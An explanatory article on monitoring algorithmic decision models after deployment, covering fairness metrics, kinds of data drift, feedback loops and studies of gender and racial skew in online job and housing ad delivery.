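# Monitoring algorithmic decisions after deployment: drift, emerging bias and effects that testing misses

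## What can change after a decision model is put into use

A decision model is a statistical or machine-learning model whose output decides, or helps someone decide, how to treat a person. Banks use such models to approve loans, hospitals to pick out patients at risk, tax assessors to value houses, and welfare offices to choose which applications to investigate. Before release, developers usually test a model on past records. These tests include fairness checks, which measure whether the model selects members of one group more often than members of another, or makes more mistakes about them. Monitoring after deployment means continuing to take these measurements while the model is used on real cases.

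A model's results can change even if nobody alters the model, because they also depend on its environment, which includes the people it scores and the prices, competitors, staff and rules around it. One such result is disparity, a measured difference between groups in decisions, errors or access. A test before release measures disparity in one environment, usually the one that past records describe. *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (2026) criticizes the usual fairness evaluations for taking that single environment for granted. When the environment changes, the test result still holds only if the change doesn't affect the disparity.

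### Measuring a disparity

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a lender has two groups of applicants, A and B. A model estimates each applicant's chance of repaying a loan, giving a score of 0.8 to people with a steady income and 0.3 to everyone else. The lender approves everyone who scores 0.8. For the sake of the arithmetic, we also assume that someone knows which declined applicants would have repaid.

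| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Approved (score 0.8) | 600 | 540 |
| Approved, and would repay | 480 | 432 |
| Declined (score 0.3) | 400 | 460 |
| Declined, but would have repaid | 120 | 138 |

The *selection rate* is the share of a group that the model selects, in this example for a loan and in others perhaps for an investigation. It is 60% in group A and 54% in group B, so the selection-rate gap is 6 percentage points. A group's *impact ratio* is its selection rate divided by the highest group's, which for group B is 54/60, or 0.90. A common American rule of thumb, the four-fifths rule, treats a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, criticises computing one such number and comparing it with a fixed threshold, because the number is unreliable for small groups. If group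 B had 50 applicants instead of 1,000, chance alone would typically shift its selection rate by about seven percentage points, which is more than the gap.

Selection rates don't measure whether the decisions were right. The *true-positive rate* is the share selected among people who have the outcome in question, here those who would repay. It is 480 of 600 in group A (80%) and 432 of 570 in group B (75.8%), a gap of 4.2 percentage points. The false-positive rate is the share selected among people who lack the outcome, which is 30% in group A and 25.1% in group B.

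A model is *calibrated by group* if people with the same score are equally likely to repay, whichever group they belong to. Here, 80% of people with a score of 0.8 repay in both groups, as do 30% of people with a score of 0.3. The model is therefore perfectly calibrated, but a creditworthy member of group B still has a smaller chance of a loan than a creditworthy member of group A. Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) note in *Retiring Adult* that when groups differ in how often the outcome occurs (here 60% against 57%), no model can be calibrated and have equal error rates across groups unless it makes no errors. Anyone who reports that a disparity grew or shrank therefore has to specify which disparity they measured.

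### Drift in the inputs, the outcomes and the link between them

Drift is a change over time in the data a model receives, or in how those data relate to the outcome. Write X for the inputs (income) and Y for the outcome (repayment). The research literature distinguishes three kinds:

- In *covariate shift*, P(X) changes while P(Y | X) stays the same. Steady incomes become rarer, but a person with a steady income repays as often as before.
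- In *prior probability shift*, P(Y) changes while P(X | Y) stays the same. Fewer people repay, but those who do have the same mix of incomes as earlier repayers, and likewise for those who don't.
- In *concept shift*, P(Y | X) changes. The same income now goes with a different chance of repaying.

As an example of a shift in input data, *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021) describes how a model that rates people by income slowly becomes outdated as wages rise across an economy. Its example of concept shift is a sudden change in the economy or in loan policy.

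In each of the three scenarios below, nobody retrains or adjusts the lender's model, group A stays as it was, and the share of group B that would repay falls from 57% to 50%. The scenarios differ only in the kind of drift.

| What changes in group B | Selection-rate gap | Impact ratio | Gap in true-positive rates | Approved in B who repay | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the test) | 6.0 points | 0.90 | 4.2 points | 80% | 75.7% |
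| P(X) | 20.0 points | 0.67 | 16.0 points | 80% | 75.0% |
| P(Y), with P(X \| Y) fixed | 9.5 points | 0.84 | 4.2 points | 75% | 75.7% |
| P(Y \| X) | 6.0 points | 0.90 | 7.6 points | 67% | 72.2% |

In the P(X) scenario, a large local employer moves its staff to casual contracts, and the number of people in group B with a steady income drops from 540 to 400. The selection-rate gap more than triples and the impact ratio falls well below four fifths. Accuracy, the share of all 2,000 applicants whom the model classifies correctly, falls by only 0.7 points, so a lender that monitored only accuracy would have no reason to investigate. The fall is small because the model is correct for 80% of the people it approves and 70% of those it declines, so moving 140 people from approved to declined reduces the number of correct decisions by only 14.

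The P(Y) scenario follows a formula that Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, use to separate the measures that drift from those that hold still:

selection rate = π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR

Here π is the share of the group with the outcome, and TPR and FPR are the true- and false-positive rates. With π at 0.50, group B's selection rate is 0.50 × 0.758 + 0.50 × 0.251, about 50.5%. Asiaee and Aryan proved that under this kind of drift a frozen model's error rates do not change in any group, while selection rates and the share of selected people who have the outcome can change. They also proved that a model better than chance cannot keep equal selection rates when the groups' π values change, unless the changes happen to offset each other. The guarantee for error rates assumes that P(X | Y) stays the same within each group. They think this is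 most plausible when the background risk changes but the link between inputs and outcome does not.

Under concept shift, the model receives the same inputs as before and approves the same people, so the difference in approval rates is still the six points found in the original test. The damage becomes visible only once repayments come in, when just 362 of the 540 approved members of group B have paid.

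Real drift seldom involves only one kind of change. Even in the P(X) scenario, the share of repayers fell, so P(Y) changed as well. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) points out this overlap between the textbook definitions and avoids it by using the term "covariate shift" only when P(X | Y) also changes.

### Where the change comes from

The symbols describe what happened to the data but not who or what caused it. Whether a test could have caught the problem depends on that cause.

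The population often changes, either because applicants differ from one year to the next or because an agency uses a model built somewhere else. Ding and colleagues used US census data to train models on one state's residents to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, then tested each model on the other 49 states. The racial gap in selection rates varied widely from state to state, even when they had adjusted the model to have no gap in its home state. Changes over time were much smaller. A model trained on nationwide data from 2014 had lost a little accuracy by 2018, and its racial gap had barely changed. This is evidence against the assumption that disparities must grow as a model ages, but there was no recession in those four years, and local changes in opposite directions can cancel out in a national figure.

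An external factor is a part of the environment that the model's owner does not control, such as another company's bids. *Fairness Under Composition* (Dwork and Ilvento, 2018) shows how such a factor can affect online advertising. Suppose a recruiter bids to show a job advertisement to a random half of the qualified women and a random half of the qualified men. A grocery delivery service bids for 60% of the same women and 20% of the same men, and always bids more. The job advertisement appears only where the grocer does not bid, so it reaches 0.4 × 0.5 = 20% of the women and 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% of the men. The recruiter has treated everyone alike, and the grocer may have good commercial reasons for its choices. Dwork and Ilvento proved that for practically any two competing tasks, some pairs of individually fair bidders produce an unfair result together, whatever rule decides who wins. The theorem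 does not establish how often this happens, but a real job advertisement did reach more men than women while rivals were paying more for women's attention. Dwork and Ilvento conclude that testing the components separately cannot establish whether the whole system is fair or unfair.

A model can also change its own environment. In a *feedback loop*, the model's decisions alter the data on which it later runs, or on which its owner judges or retrains it. Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, sorted such loops by the part of the process that the decision acts on:

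- It can change who turns up, as when students from a group with many rejections stop applying to a university.
- It can change the people themselves, as when recommended news articles shift a reader's opinions.
- It can change their recorded features: a repaid loan raises a credit score and a default lowers it.
- It can change the outcome: a high interest rate, set because the model predicted default, makes default more likely.
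- It can change the training data, because a lender finds out whether someone repays only if it lends.

Outcomes that exist only for the people a decision selected are called selective labels, and they hamper monitoring as much as retraining. Pagan and colleagues found that feedback loops can reinforce a bias, sustain it or reduce it, so the presence of a loop is not enough to predict which way D will move.

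Finally, the owner may update the model, often to repair drift. Then m and E have both changed, and the total change in disparity splits into two parts:

D(m′, E′) − D(m, E) = [D(m′, E′) − D(m, E′)] + [D(m, E′) − D(m, E)]

The first bracket is the effect of the update in today's environment, and the second is what would have happened to the old model anyway. Ceross and Zhu (2026), in *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating*, estimate the first by running the updated model and a frozen copy of the original on the same people. In one of their illustrations, which uses employment records from 29 US states, the direction of the effect depends on E. Updating narrowed the gap in false-positive rates between White and Black people by 0.69 points when every survey record counted equally, but widened it by 0.53 points when each record counted for the number of people it represents, although the predictions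 were identical. In both calculations, the false-positive rate for Black people was higher with the updated model than with the frozen one, so they were treated worse even when the gap narrowed. Any report of a gap should therefore also give each group's own rates.

A model's general performance after an update also isn't enough to tell whether its disparities have changed. *Time to Fake It* (2026) followed a detector of fake face images as it was retrained on eleven image generators in turn. On two of the earlier test sets, the detector had forgotten relatively little, between 4% and 13%, but its fairness had worsened substantially.

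### What a sandbox test, a live pilot and monitoring observe

A *sandbox test* is a trial of a system in a controlled setting before general use. The tester chooses E, typically a set of past records, and can often compute every measure in the lender's first table. The tester can also try environments that do not exist yet. If the lender had reduced the number of steady incomes in group B's records, the 20-point gap would have appeared before release. Chen, Raab and colleagues, in *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift*, derived a bound that helps a little when the new environment differs from the tested one by no more than a stated amount. But someone has to think of the right change to test it, or know its size to apply the bound. A sandbox also contains no rival bidders unless the tester adds them, and no busy staff who override the model.

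A *live pilot*, a limited trial on real cases with real consequences, tests a model with the present population, current prices and actual staff, but it covers few cases over a short period. A three-month pilot at one office is weak evidence about other offices, and it is too short to show a feedback loop that runs through next year's applicants. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, counts a system as deployed once it is in at least partial working operation. By that definition, a system in a pilot is already deployed, and the people in the pilot need the same protection as later ones.

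Continuous monitoring tracks D as m and E change, for as long as the model is in use. It is the only one of these methods that can detect a slow loop or a rival's new budget, and statistical alarms can help to separate real changes from noise. Its weakness is that some checks need true outcomes. Rao and colleagues list drift among the things that practitioners find hard to detect, and note that true outcomes often come late, cost a lot to collect or never arrive. The lender can compute its selection-rate gap and impact ratio on the day it makes its decisions. It can check calibration at a score of 0.8 once the loans have run their course, but never at 0.3, because nobody with that score received a loan. It also can't compute the gap in true-positive rates, because it would have to count the 138 people in group B whom it turned away and who would have repaid their loans.

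## The gender-neutral job advertisement that reached more men

In 2016 a small website about careers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) advertised on Facebook in 191 countries. The advertisement read "Information about STEM careers", and the site asked Facebook to show it to both men and women aged 18 and over. Lambrecht and Tucker (2019) ran the campaigns with the site and reported in *Algorithmic Bias?* that Facebook showed the advertisement to many more men than women. They concluded that this happened mainly because other advertisers would pay more to reach women.

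*Ad delivery* is the platform's choice of which users in the advertiser's target audience see an advertisement. *Skew* is a difference in make-up between the audience an advertisement could have reached and the audience it did reach.

### One advertisement in 191 countries

The site ran a separate campaign in each country, with the same advertisement and the same targeting. It initially offered at most $0.20 per click. At the end of each day, it paused any campaign that had passed 5,000 viewers. If a campaign had not reached 5,000 people after a week, the site raised its maximum bid, though never above $0.60. It raised the bid in 29 countries, mostly richer ones such as Switzerland and the United States, where advertising costs more.

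Facebook reported impressions (the number of times it showed the advertisement) and clicks by age and sex. These are the totals for all countries:

| Age | Men's impressions | Women's impressions | Women's per 100 men's | Men's clicks | Women's clicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–24 | 746,719 | 649,590 | 87 | 1,156 | 1,171 |
| 25–34 | 662,996 | 495,996 | 75 | 873 | 758 |
| 35–44 | 412,457 | 283,596 | 69 | 501 | 480 |
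| 45–54 | 307,701 | 224,809 | 73 | 413 | 414 |
| 55–64 | 209,608 | 176,454 | 84 | 320 | 363 |
| 65+ | 192,317 | 153,470 | 80 | 307 | 321 |
| All | 2,531,798 | 1,983,915 | 78 | 3,570 | 3,507 |

Men received 28% more impressions than women. The gap in people reached was probably larger, because women who saw the advertisement tended to see it more times than men did. In a regression that allowed for differences between countries, the average campaign reached about 400 fewer women than men in the 25–34 age group, and about 100 fewer among people over 65.

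### Clicks, users and national attitudes

Women clicked on the advertisement more often than men, with an average click rate of 0.167% compared with 0.131%. A lack of interest among women therefore doesn't seem to explain why Facebook showed it to fewer of them, even though Facebook favours advertisements that it expects people to click. Lambrecht and Tucker had also asked 152 Americans how likely they would be to click, and men and women gave almost the same answers.

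They also considered whether Facebook aimed for equal numbers of clicks from each group and therefore needed to show the ad to fewer women. They rejected this explanation because clicks varied so much between age groups and they knew of no evidence that Facebook had such a policy. However, comparing age groups doesn't test whether Facebook balanced clicks between the sexes. Men's and women's clicks are close within most age groups, and their totals differ by less than 2%, so the table doesn't rule out such a policy.

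A shortage of women on Facebook does not explain the skew in the United States, where women made up 54% of users and liked and commented on more posts than men. Facebook's advertising tool counted 33 million American women with an interest in science or engineering, against 26 million men. Worldwide, women were 59% of active users but held only 44% of profiles, which matches their 44% share of the advertisement's impressions. Because the site stopped each campaign at a similar size whatever the country's population, the right baseline would be the mix of men and women among each country's users rather than either worldwide figure. The regressions did not include that mix, so the evidence of skew is firmer for the United States than for the world as a whole.

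Facebook's system might also have learned local prejudice from earlier campaigns. Lambrecht and Tucker used World Bank data to compare countries above and below the median for women's employment, girls' primary and secondary schooling, an index of equality policies, and national income. None of these made a statistically significant difference to the gap in people reached. The comparison was crude, because the equality index covered only 42 countries and the researchers counted countries without data as below the median. When they repeated it with impressions, two of the measures did make a difference. The gap was wider where more women worked and narrower where more girls attended secondary school, a pattern that is hard to explain by local prejudice alone.

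### How the ad auction works

This left the price. Facebook does not sell a fixed number of views to each advertiser but holds an auction whenever it has a space to fill. Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through optimization*, describe the process, which runs roughly as follows:

1. The advertiser supplies the advertisement, chooses a target audience, and sets a maximum bid or a budget. If it sets only a budget, the platform bids on its behalf.
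2. A user opens a page with room for an advertisement. The platform gathers all the advertisements whose target audience includes this user.
3. The platform ranks them. Facebook's ranking combines the bid, an estimate of how likely people are to respond, and an assessment of quality and relevance.
4. The top-ranked advertisement appears. In a *second-price auction*, the winner pays only the runner-up's bid. According to Celis, Mehrotra and Vishnoi (2019), in *Toward Controlling Discrimination in Online Ad Auctions*, both Google and Facebook used variants of this design.
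5. The losers pay nothing, so the prices of the auctions they lost never enter their average costs.

The last step explains how the site could pay almost the same average price for a man's click ($0.12086) as for a woman's ($0.12087), even if women were more expensive to reach. These averages cover only the auctions that the site won. Its maximum bid was the same for everyone, so it could win only when the price was low enough. If rivals pushed the price above that limit in more of the auctions for women, the site would lose those auctions and still pay the same price in the ones it won.

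To estimate what rivals were bidding, Lambrecht and Tucker collected the bids that Facebook suggested to advertisers for each age group and sex in each country. The average suggestion was 45 cents, and it was about 5 cents higher for women than for men. They estimated the premium for women at about 1 cent for ages 18–24, 12 cents for 25–34, 10 cents for 35–44, 3 cents for 45–54 and 8 cents for 55 and over, though all these estimates are imprecise. The estimates for people under 45 fit the table well, since the youngest adults also had the smallest gap in impressions. The fit is worse for older people, because the gap was wide at 45–54, where the premium was small, and narrower at 55 and over, where the premium was larger.

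Advertisers may have had a commercial reason to pay more to show ads to women. Lambrecht and Tucker obtained data from an American retailer of household goods that had run identical campaigns for men and for women. Among people who clicked on an ad, women were more likely to put something in their shopping cart, and the difference was largest among the young. The data come from only one retailer, but they show why a shop might outbid a careers website to show an ad to a young woman.

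They then ran similar STEM advertisements in the United States on three other platforms:

| Platform | Men's impressions | Women's impressions | Women's per 100 men's | Click rate, men / women | Cost per click, men / women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google display network | 38,000 | 26,817 | 71 | 0.97% / 1.71% | $0.19 / $0.20 |
| Instagram | 9,595 | 1,560 | 16 | 0.59% / 0.27% | $0.95 / $1.74 |
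| Twitter | 66,243 | 52,363 | 79 | not reported | not reported |

Men saw more of the advertisements everywhere, though the causes may differ. On Instagram, men also clicked more often, so the platform's predictions could have widened the gap.

The price explanation is an inference. Lambrecht and Tucker call their work a field test rather than a field experiment because they did not randomise anything. They tested a single advertisement and could not see rivals' actual bids or Facebook's ranking code. They used suggested bids as a stand-in for competition, and they describe their evidence on competition as "suggestive rather than conclusive". They also could not tell how far the algorithm itself was biased.

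Ali and colleagues later tested the explanation more directly by running one advertisement with daily budgets from $1 to $50 and changing nothing else. The share of men in the audience fell as the budget rose, with a correlation of −0.88 when they targeted all American users. This is consistent with a small budget buying mostly the users who are cheaper to reach, and with those users being mostly men. In other experiments, they found that the platform's predictions about who would be interested also skewed the audience.

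### An invented auction

In Dwork and Ilvento's example, a grocer's higher bids were enough to create a skew. The invented numbers below add prices to show what would appear on the advertiser's bills. A careers site bids 20 cents per click for everyone. The platform expects every user to be equally likely to click every advertisement, so the highest bidder wins and pays the runner-up's bid. One thousand men and one thousand women each open a page.

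The highest rival bid is 12 cents for 800 of the men and 25 cents for the other 200. The bids for the women would be the same, but a clothing retailer bids 25 cents for another 300 of them, so the highest rival bid is 12 cents for 500 women and 25 cents for the other 500.

| Situation | Men reached | Women reached | Impact ratio | Price per click, men | Price per click, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
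| Retailer bids for women | 800 | 500 | 0.63 | 12 cents | 12 cents |
| Retailer stops | 800 | 800 | 1.00 | 12 cents | 12 cents |
| Retailer bids, careers site raises its bid to 30 cents | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.00 | 14.6 cents | 18.5 cents |

In the first row, the site reaches far fewer women than men but pays the same per click for both. The skew disappears when the retailer ends its campaign, even though the site has changed nothing and the platform applies the same rule. It also disappears if the site bids enough to win every auction, which is the only case where the site can see from its bills that women cost more to reach.

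The retailer doesn't need to value women much more highly to have this effect. A bid of 21 cents would have won it the same 300 auctions. *Individual Fairness in Advertising Auctions through Inverse Proportionality*, a 2020 paper on auction design, identifies this as a general weakness of auctions in which the highest bid wins, since two users who attract similar bids can see completely different advertisements.

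### Whether a test would have found the skew

Lambrecht and Tucker argue that publishing the platform's code would not have helped regulators foresee the result. Inspectors would probably have found an algorithm that kept advertisers' costs down, which looks harmless to anyone who doesn't know that women cost more to reach. A sandbox test has the same limitation, because rivals' bids are private, keep changing and are absent unless the tester adds them.

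One obvious answer is for the tester to add them. Celis and colleagues did something close to this with about 20 million bids that advertisers had placed in Yahoo's search auctions in 2002 and 2003. They treated each pair of related keywords as two types of user. In 3,282 of 14,380 pairs, at least one advertiser had a badly unbalanced audience, with less than 30% of its wins coming from one of the two keywords. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes a simulation that starts with no differences between men and women, then varies how much the platform gains by showing women something else.

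So a simulated market can reveal this kind of skew if someone suspects it and has realistic bids. In 2016 any advertiser could have looked up Facebook's suggested bids for men and women separately, put them into a simulation and seen the danger. But Facebook normally displayed one average for the whole target audience, so an advertiser had to look for the difference, and Facebook later changed its reporting, which made the data harder to collect. A simulation also goes out of date when the bids change. In the invented auction, a test that left out the retailer would have given an impact ratio of 1.00.

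A live pilot runs against real rival advertisers, so nobody has to guess their bids. Lambrecht and Tucker's field test was in effect a live pilot, and it found the skew. At about 12 cents each, its 7,077 clicks would have cost roughly $850. The claim that testing misses external factors is therefore right about code inspection and sandboxes without rivals, but too strong if testing includes live pilots that count results by sex.

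A pilot can't establish that its result will last. In *Into the Unknown*, Corpus and Koenecke (2026) studied two Google Search campaigns that a US state agency ran over 31 weeks to promote its resources for small businesses. In the campaign that Google optimised for clicks, men received 55% of the impressions for which Google had inferred a sex. The skew towards men was consistent, so a short pilot would probably have found it. In the other campaign, which Google optimised for useful activity on the agency's website, the split between men and women fluctuated without a consistent skew, so the result of a one-week pilot would have depended on the week. Corpus and Koenecke could not isolate the causes. Men also clicked more often in the first campaign, so prices need not have caused its skew.

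Monitoring this kind of skew takes little extra work. Ali and colleagues note that Facebook gave advertisers frequently updated counts by age and sex while a campaign was running, though not by race. The STEM site already checked its campaigns every day to decide which to pause. If it had also checked women's share of the impressions, it could have seen the gap within days and tested whether a higher bid reduced it. Higher bids did not generally remove the gap. Lambrecht and Tucker found broadly the same pattern in the 29 countries where the site had raised its maximum bid, although the sample there was too small to compare age groups.

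### A disparity that more data should reduce

A gap in advertising can also come from a shortage of data, and it then changes differently over time. In *Apparent algorithmic discrimination and real-time algorithmic learning in digital search advertising*, Lambrecht and Tucker (2024) set up 865 campaigns on Google Search. Each campaign showed an advertisement for federal government jobs to people who searched for a particular full name. Half the names had a first name typical of Black Americans, and the other half had one typical of white Americans. After six weeks, 22% of the campaigns for Black names were still eligible to appear, compared with 11% of those for white names.

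People who searched for the two sets of names clicked at almost the same rate, 0.53% and 0.56%, but people searched for the white names more often. The average campaign for a white name had 88 impressions, and the average campaign for a Black name had 13. Google's system gives an advertisement a quality score only after it has had some impressions, and this advertisement's score was always low. The system had scored 95% of the campaigns for white names but only 74% of those for Black names, so more of the campaigns for Black names were still running. Among names with similar numbers of searches, Lambrecht and Tucker found no significant difference in whether the advertisement was eligible to run.

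They concluded that advertisers' willingness to pay played only a small part, but this may understate its role. Adjusting for the estimated bid needed to appear on the first page cut the gap from 11.1 to 6.5 percentage points, a reduction of about two fifths. When they also adjusted for the number of impressions and searches, the remaining gap was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

If this explanation is right, the disparity should fade as the rarer names accumulate enough impressions for a score, although the researchers did not follow the campaigns that far. By then, a larger share of the smaller group would already have seen the advertisement. In their example, a system needs 100 views from each group to learn that an advertisement is unwelcome, which is a third of a group of 300 but only about 3% of a group of 3,000. The STEM advertisement's skew would not fade in this way, because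 more impressions do not lower a rival's bid. An advertiser who finds a gap in the first week therefore needs to know how many impressions each group has had, and to keep measuring. Lambrecht and Tucker recommend that advertisers check throughout a campaign whether each group is seeing their advertisements equally.

### Why the advertiser could not simply target women

The natural remedy for a skew is to run separate campaigns for men and women and spend more on whichever group costs more to reach. Lambrecht and Tucker tried this with the STEM advertisement, but Facebook refused to approve it. Its rules did not allow employment advertisers to exclude either sex, and it cited federal law against discrimination in employment. The retailers bidding up the price of women's attention faced no such restriction, so a rule against discriminatory targeting prevented the advertiser from correcting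 a skew that the retailers' targeting had helped to cause.

The restriction is still common. In 2019 Facebook ended targeting by gender for housing, employment and credit advertisements as part of a legal settlement. Google's *Employment in personalized advertising* policy prohibits it for job advertisements in the United States and Canada.

The state agency in Corpus and Koenecke's study was promoting business resources rather than jobs, so it could try separate campaigns for men and women. When it split its click-optimised campaign this way, it divided its spending almost exactly in half, but men still received 52.2% of the impressions because women cost more to reach. Nasr and Tschantz (2019) had warned in *Bidding Strategies with Gender Nondiscrimination Constraints for Online Ad Auctions* that equal budgets buy equal audiences only if both groups cost the same to reach. Separate campaigns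 also raised the agency's cost per impression.

A job advertiser can still raise its bid for everyone. *Bidding Strategies for Proportional Representation in Advertisement Campaigns* (2023) describes how to choose a single bid that wins the same share of auctions for men as for women. However, the method requires the range of prices for each sex, which advertisers usually don't know.

Nasr and Tschantz propose adjusting each bid to keep the audience balanced. In one example, an advertiser values every viewer at 20, while rivals bid 21 for women and 5 for men. The numbers of men and women it reaches may never differ by more than one. Suppose a woman and then two men come up for auction. If the advertiser bids 20 each time, it is outbid for the woman and may reach only one of the men, for a gain of 15. If it bids 22 for the woman, it pays 21 and loses 1, but it can then reach both men, for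 a total gain of 29. This strategy requires the advertiser to bid differently for men and women, so it conflicts with the same ban on targeting by gender.

The platform has more freedom, because it sees all the bids and runs the auction. Lambrecht and Tucker suggested that platforms let advertisers choose to distribute an advertisement equally. Meta, Facebook's owner, later built a system to correct skew during delivery. Celis and colleagues estimated from the Yahoo bids that a platform could give every advertiser a perfectly balanced audience and lose less than 5% of its revenue.

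## Paired-advertisement experiments that isolate the platform's part

Lambrecht and Tucker could not tell how much of the STEM advertisement's skew came from rivals' bids and how much from Facebook's own predictions. An outsider can separate the two by running a pair of advertisements side by side and comparing who sees each one. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021), in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, list four sources of skew that such a comparison has to deal with:

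- **Targeting.** The advertiser may choose an audience that is already unbalanced.
- **The platform's delivery algorithm.** It may favour some users because it predicts that they will find the advertisement relevant or respond to it.
- **The advertiser's objective.** An advertiser can ask for as many viewers as possible or for as many clicks or applications as possible, and groups may differ in how often they click.
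- **Outside factors.** More men than women may be online that day, or rivals may be paying more to reach women.

The auditor launches both advertisements at the same time, with the same budget, objective and target audience, so both face the same competing advertisements and the same mix of people online. If a retailer has pushed up the price of reaching women, the share of women should fall equally in both audiences. If one advertisement still reaches a larger share of women than the other, the cause must be how the platform handles their content, since nothing else differs. The auditor therefore compares the two audiences with each other rather than with an even split.

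### Budgets, pictures and invisible pictures

Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues introduced this design in *Discrimination through optimization*, for which they spent more than $8,500 on Facebook advertisements. These are some of their results, including those of the budget test described earlier:

| What differed | Share of men in the two audiences |
|---|---|
| Daily budget: lowest / highest | over 55% / under 45% |
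| Web link only: bodybuilding / cosmetics | 48% / 40% |
| Complete advertisement: bodybuilding / cosmetics | over 75% / under 10% |
| Invisible picture: stereotypically male / female | about 60% / about 45% |
| Job: lumber industry / supermarket cashier | 90% / 15% |

The budget test supports the market-price explanation. Larger budgets also reached relatively more women when the researchers targeted random lists of phone numbers instead of all American users, though the correlation was weaker (−0.73). A swing of ten percentage points is large enough to account for a skew like that of the STEM advertisement, where 56% of impressions went to men.

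But the test doesn't prove that prices caused that skew. Facebook was optimizing for clicks, so it would spend a small budget on the users likely to provide the most clicks for the money. It may have favored men because they were cheaper to reach or because the system expected them to click. Nobody ran a comparison advertisement alongside the STEM one, so the skew can't be divided between the two causes.

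In the other experiments, the researchers gave the advertisements equal budgets, usually $20 a day. They began with almost empty advertisements that linked to a bodybuilding or a cosmetics website, then added the headline, text and picture. The headline and text had little effect on who saw the advertisements, but the picture had a large one. The skew appeared at the start of the run, before many users could have responded. When the researchers swapped the pictures on two running advertisements after six and a half hours, the proportions of men and women reversed within an hour, with no noticeable change in how often either sex clicked.

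This suggested that Facebook's software was classifying the pictures automatically. To check, Ali and colleagues took ten pictures, five that they expected to interest men and five women, and made them 98% transparent, so that people saw a white square but the image file still held all the data. Facebook delivered the invisible pictures to much the same audiences as the visible ones, so viewers' reactions to the pictures could not have caused the difference between the two sets' audiences.

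This part of the skew does not take months to develop, so a short live pilot could detect it. The result would apply only to the advertisement as tested, because changing the photograph may change the audience within the hour.

### Advertisements for jobs and homes

The researchers then targeted the same audience with advertisements for eleven kinds of job, using five pictures for each. Besides the gap between lumber workers and cashiers, they found that the audience reached by the taxi driver advertisements was about 75% Black, while the audience reached by the lumber advertisements was more than 70% white.

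Facebook did not report viewers' race, so the researchers inferred it from location. Using North Carolina's public voter records, which include names, addresses and race, they uploaded lists of white voters from one set of regions and Black voters from another. Facebook's report of where people saw the advertisement then indicated their race. The researchers excluded the roughly 10% of delivery that fell outside these regions.

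The researchers used the same method for housing. An estimated 27% of the audience for luxury rentals was white, compared with 49% for cheap houses for sale. They found little difference between men and women in these tests. All these figures describe their own advertisements, and another employer's lumber advertisement might reach a different audience.

### Similar jobs with different workforces

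A platform could reply that more men than women are qualified to work as lumberjacks. This matters legally in the United States, where Title VII, the federal law against employment discrimination, allows some preferences based on genuine job requirements. Imana and colleagues therefore paired jobs that require similar qualifications but have different workforces:

| Job | Employer or industry with more men | Employer or industry with more women |
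|---|---|---|
| Delivery driver | Domino's: 98% of drivers are men | Instacart: over 50% of drivers are women |
| Software engineer | Nvidia: 19% of all employees are women | Netflix: 35% of technical staff are women |
| Sales associate | Leith Automotive: women hold 17.9% of such jobs in car dealerships | Reeds Jewelers: women hold 62% of such jobs in jewellery shops |

Anyone qualified to deliver pizza is probably also qualified to deliver groceries. If the platform shows the Instacart advertisement to relatively more women, differences in qualifications are unlikely to explain it. The system may instead have learned who already does each job.

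Facebook reported viewers' sex, but LinkedIn reported only their county. The researchers therefore uploaded lists of male voters from half of North Carolina's counties and female voters from the other half, so that a viewer's county revealed their sex. They swapped the halves in some runs so that differences between counties would not be mistaken for differences between men and women. Only about 12% of the names matched a LinkedIn account. LinkedIn also hid counties with one or two viewers, which left 31% to 44% of the impressions unidentified in one set of runs.

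They ran each pair on three audiences in February 2021 and set both platforms to find people likely to act on the advertisement. Facebook's delivery differed significantly between the paired advertisements in all nine comparisons, in the direction of the existing workforces. LinkedIn's differed significantly in only one of nine, and that difference was barely significant.

### Testing the difference in skew

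Two audiences will rarely contain exactly the same share of women, even if the platform treats both advertisements alike. The researchers used a *Z-test* to judge whether a difference was larger than chance would normally produce:

Z = (s₁ − s₂) / √[s(1 − s)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here s₁ and s₂ are the shares of women in the two audiences, n₁ and n₂ are the audience sizes, and s is the share of women in both audiences combined. The denominator is the typical size of a chance difference. If Z is above 1.96 or below −1.96, a difference this large would arise by chance less than 5% of the time.

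In one LinkedIn run, women accounted for 232 of the 426 identified impressions for Instacart (54.5%) and 233 of the 474 for Domino's (49.2%). The difference is 5.3 percentage points, with a standard error of 3.3 points, so Z is about 1.6. This result is not statistically significant, but it doesn't rule out a skew on LinkedIn. The same difference would have been significant with slightly more than one and a half times as many impressions.

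The other pairs on that audience make a consistent skew less likely. The share of women was only 0.5 points higher for Netflix than for Nvidia, but 6.1 points lower for the jeweller than for the car dealer. Differences that change direction look more like noise than a system copying existing workforces. The one significant LinkedIn result is also weak evidence, because nine independent tests have about a 37% chance of producing at least one false alarm at this threshold.

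Facebook's results are much harder to attribute to chance, with Z-scores of 11 or more for the sales jobs. But the test assumes that observations are independent, which only the platform can check. If the same people saw an advertisement several times, the true uncertainty is larger than the formula gives.

### Whose choice caused the difference

The researchers had asked Facebook to find applicants rather than viewers, so Facebook could have blamed the skew on the advertiser's objective. They repeated the Facebook runs and asked the platform to reach as many people as possible instead. The gaps shrank but remained significant in at least two of the three runs for every job. It therefore seems that the objective increased the skew but was not its only cause.

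One objection is that the paired jobs may require different qualifications. In MIT Technology Review's *Facebook's ad algorithms are still excluding women from seeing jobs* (2021), Piotr Sapiezynski, who had worked on the 2019 study but not on this one, accepted that this might be true of selling cars and selling jewellery. He thought the differences between delivering pizza and delivering groceries were negligible, which makes the delivery-driver advertisements the strongest pair.

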